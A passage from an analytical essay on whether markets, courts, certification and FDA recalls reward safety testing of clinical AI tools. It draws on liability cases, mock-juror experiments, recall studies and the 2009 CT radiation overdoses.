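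Other ways of paying have their own problems. If buyers pay, each can wait for another to buy the report and pass it on. If the government pays, it has to find the money and resist lobbying. A single certifier for a whole country would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient one, but Akerlof warned that institutions that solve the problem of hidden quality tend to concentrate power.

An AI certificate that brings no payment, unlike hospital accreditation in the US, is worth its fee only if it wins customers. *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2015) examines when a certificate does that, using data from eBay's British site, where some sellers carry a "top rated" badge. The badge raised demand most when few rivals had one, when the market was crowded, and when the seller had a short track record. If the same holds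 for clinical AI, a certificate would be worth much more to a start-up than to Epic, and its value would shrink as more products earned it. The effect on hospitals could be weaker, since they spend far more per purchase than eBay shoppers and can ask more questions.

### Whom do patients sue?

Courts could strengthen the incentive to test by making developers or hospitals pay for more of the harm. So far American courts have done this unevenly. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and analysed 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, in medicine and elsewhere. Patients who sued developers struggled for several reasons:

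- Courts hesitate to treat software as a product, so the usual rules on defective products may not apply.
- In most states the patient has to show that a reasonable, safer design was possible, which is hard to do with a model whose workings nobody can inspect.
- For some devices, FDA authorisation blocks injury claims in state courts.

When FDA review protects a developer from lawsuits, it can weaken another incentive for safety, because the developer has less to fear from a fault that the FDA missed.

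Liability for a clinical AI tool's error can fall on the physicians who use it, as *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023) shows. A heart-screening program wrongly classed a young adult with a family history of heart defects as normal, and the patient died weeks later. The court dismissed the negligence claim against the developer, partly because its licence gave physicians the final decision. It let the claim against the physicians go to trial, on the argument that they should have scrutinised the program's result or reached the right answer themselves. In *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues argue that this is unfair to clinicians, who bear the legal consequences of advice they can neither fully understand nor control. It is also inefficient, because the people with the most reason to fear a lawsuit cannot retrain the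 model.

Contracts can change who pays for harm. Morgan Lewis' *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026), a law firm's guide for healthcare buyers, recommends dividing liability by cause. For example, the developer would be liable for design faults and biased output, and the hospital for poor data, bad configuration or misuse. In the invented case above, if a contract made the developer pay for 60% of the harm, spending $50,000 on testing would save it $120,000 a year, so it would test. The guide also suggests requiring developers to carry insurance, which could help even when no one sues, if insurers charge careless developers more.

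Few contracts seem to look like this. Most AI vendors disclaim any warranty that their output is accurate, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist*, and Physicians Practice (2026) reports that many practices sign without clear answers about liability. Mello and Guha thought hospitals could negotiate better terms because many developers were competing for contracts and patient data. That is more plausible for a large health system choosing among a dozen AI scribes than for a rural hospital whose electronic records vendor offers the only suitable tool.

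Common legal advice may help developers. Morgan Lewis recommends that the provider keep final authority over clinical decisions, which is medically sensible, but a similar clause helped the developer in *Sampson* escape the claim.

A large increase in liability can also drive suppliers away. When the legal risk rose sharply for companies that sold polymers to makers of medical implants, they restricted supply, and innovation in implants fell. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) summarises this study alongside two others that suggest liability encourages innovation. Firms with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research in the 1980s, and inventors filed fewer medical device patents in states that had reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims. A company that sells a general-purpose language model could be in a similar position to the polymer suppliers, earning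 little from each medical use and facing a large claim if one goes wrong, so it might forbid such uses. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a 2026 analysis of official guidance on AI scribes, notes that Ontario already tells healthcare providers to be wary of vendors that disclaim use in "high-risk contexts", since most healthcare is high-risk.

### What mock jurors think of doctors who use AI

Few AI malpractice cases have reached a verdict, so researchers have used experiments to estimate how jurors would react. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave about 2,000 US adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether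 a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in the US and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

| AI's advice and physician's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
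|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups judged physicians more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, physicians gained little or nothing by refusing it. Fear of lawsuits may therefore be a smaller obstacle to following AI than many lawyers and doctors assume. Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. People may have become less impressed by AI, although the two samples could also have differed in other ways.

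The penalty looks larger when the AI was right and the doctor wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed:

- With no AI in the story, 56% of participants sided with the patient.
- When the AI had missed the bleed too, 50% did.
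- When the AI had found it, nearly 75% did.

Jurors who learn how often an AI system is wrong seem to blame the doctor less. In one study, where the doctor and the AI had both missed a bleed, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from a half to a third when they were told how often the AI's all-clears were wrong. This gives hospitals a financial reason, apart from winning customers, to measure a tool's errors. That reason isn't always strong enough, and testing can also hurt a hospital in court. If it found a serious weakness and kept using the tool, it would have created evidence against itself.

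Blame also depends on how the radiologist uses the AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, by some of the same researchers, reports that nearly 75% of 282 mock jurors blamed a radiologist who looked at a scan once, after the AI had flagged it. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result. In the buyer's rule, a second reading lowers the hospital's share of the harm but takes up some of the time the tool was meant to save.

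Radiologists who expect to be blamed for disagreeing with AI have a reason to go along with it. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology studies, warned that patients would then get unnecessary scans and follow-up care. Liability could therefore worsen automation bias, even as it makes hospitals more careful about which tools they buy. The participants in all these experiments read short case descriptions, without hearing from lawyers or rival experts or deliberating with other jurors, and most real malpractice claims settle before trial. The experiments are a better guide to the direction of jurors' reactions than to their size.

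### Do poorly tested devices get recalled more?

A developer that tests a device poorly also risks a recall. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Makers had recalled 60 of them, and 43% of the 182 recall events came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all devices cleared through the same route. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. After adjustment for the type of company, year and specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

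Listed companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the team had expected such companies to manage risk better. The researchers suggest that investors may press for faster launches. Other possible explanations are that listed companies sell more scanners and other hardware, have more units in use, and are better at detecting and reporting faults.

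Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that makers had recalled 12.1% of AI devices that combined software with hardware and only 2.1% of those that were software alone. Makers had also recalled 7.8% of devices with no clinical study, compared with 2.6% of those with one, but this gap shrank in a model that accounted for hardware and other features. In that model, the estimated risk of a recall within a year for a typical radiology device that combined software and hardware was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and both estimates were very uncertain.

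Clinical studies probably do go with fewer recalls, but the link is weaker than it looks from the first figures. It may not be causal, since a careful company may both run studies and write better software. The threat of a recall also gives companies only a modest incentive to run studies. If a recall cost a company $5 million, an invented figure, and a study cut the first-year risk from 4.9% to 3.7%, the study would save about $60,000 in expected recall costs. That would pay for a small test on stored scans but nowhere near a large trial. Many recalls also stay open for a long time. When Lee and colleagues collected their data, 59% were still unresolved, and 20 had been open for more than three years.

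Recalls could cost developers much more if they discourage future buyers. The findings have at least reached some of those buyers. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* recommends that healthcare leaders pay closer attention to validation. But nobody has yet shown that hospitals buy less from companies that have recalled an AI device.

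### What happened when radiation accidents made the news

The best evidence that buyers will pay for safety comes from CT scanners. In October 2009, Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation because staff had reset a scanner incorrectly. The *New York Times* ran more than 20 articles on medical radiation over the next two years. Galasso and Luo used this publicity to study what happens when people start to worry about an existing risk.

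From 2010, patents on radiation safety ran about 110% above the level expected from a comparison with other patents for the same kinds of scanner. Applications to the FDA for new radiation-based scanners rose by about 30% relative to other devices, and the rise came from products whose summaries mentioned dose. Hospitals and clinics became about 25% more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine. Medicare patients had about 20% fewer high-radiation procedures than the trend for other scans implied.

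Some of the safer technology was decades old. Engineers had known since the 1970s how to build an image by repeatedly refining a first guess, a method that needs much less radiation. Manufacturers had shelved it because it took about 45 minutes to produce one slice, compared with 30 seconds for the usual method. Faster computers helped bring it back, but it was still slower, and radiologists needed about three months to get used to the pictures. Manufacturers invested in it heavily once customers were willing to give up some speed and image quality for a lower dose. The scanners on sale before 2009 were less safe than they could have been, partly because customers hadn't been asking for safer ones.

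Large companies gained most. Safety patents rose by 280% among the five biggest manufacturers and by 110% among smaller ones. The five included GE, which made the scanner involved, although the hospital, not GE, had made the mistake.

The same thing could happen in clinical AI, but the conditions in the radiation case were unusually favourable. Buyers can compare the radiation dose of different machines, whereas no single figure captures how safe a sepsis model is. Manufacturers faced pressure from the government as well as from customers. The FDA investigated and wrote to their association, and Congress held a hearing. The response also did harm that is easy to miss, because some of the scans that patients no longer had would have been useful.

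### Does safety win customers?

People who sell clinical AI, and some who use it, often say that safety is good business. *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (2026), written by a physician for KevinMD, argues that the companies that succeed in clinical markets will be those that share risk honestly, with clear claims about performance and real compensation when the tool fails. OpenAI and Anthropic made a related pitch in January 2026, when both launched products for healthcare organisations and advertised support for compliance with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. But any company that handles patient records for a hospital has to comply with that law, so compliance gets a product considered but doesn't set it apart from its rivals.

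The opposing view is that speed and integration drive adoption more than proof of safety does. The hospital surveys support this view, because a hospital's record supplier predicted its use of AI about as well as its testing did. The spread of AI scribes before any trial also supports it. Device makers can also win customers in ways other than proving safety. Bergman and colleagues found that makers of AI devices raised their payments to clinicians from $5.3 million in 2017 to $14.5 million in 2023, and they cite earlier research in which physicians were substantially more likely to use implants from companies that paid them. These payments may appeal to device makers partly because they are small next to the cost of a large trial.

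The two sides are partly talking about different times. Bad results reduce sales once buyers know about them, as the maker of the CoStar stent found. Until then, safety tends to be an entry requirement, as it was when NHS hospitals chose AI for chest scans. Companies therefore have good reason to meet the requirement but little reason to exceed it. They would have more reason to exceed it if hospitals could compare tools on a few agreed measures, such as the share of alarms that prove correct at hospitals like their own.

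Epic can sell an average tool to hospitals that already trust the company and run its software. A start-up has to give those hospitals a reason to take on another supplier, and published trial results could be one.

### What medicine can't show about other AI companies

Medicine is a good place to look for a market that rewards safety. Unlike most other AI products, many clinical tools need a regulator's permission before companies can sell them. Hospitals are also expert customers with lawyers, technical staff and a duty to their patients, which people who download a chatbot usually lack. If hospitals find it hard to reward safety they can't see, consumers will probably find it harder.

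Harm is also easier to trace in medicine. Cedars-Sinai could count its 206 overexposed patients because it knew who they were and what dose each received. Even so, the patients in Mello and Guha's cases often struggled to show how a program had caused their injury. If a general-purpose assistant gave slightly worse financial advice to millions of people, few would find out, and perhaps no one would lose enough to sue.

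A doctor who checks a tool's output can catch its mistakes, which makes the tool safer than it would be if used by someone without medical training. But the doctor also takes on blame that might otherwise fall on the developer. A company that sells directly to the public has no clinician to make the final decision, so in that respect it could have a stronger reason to test its product than a company that sells to hospitals.

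The biggest difference is that an AI model can harm people who never agreed to use it. A hospital loses something when its patients come to harm, because they are its customers. But when someone uses an AI model to break into another company's computers, almost none of the damage falls on the person who bought access to the model. The buyer's share, *s*, is close to zero, so even perfect evidence that a rival model was harder to misuse would give that buyer almost no reason to switch.
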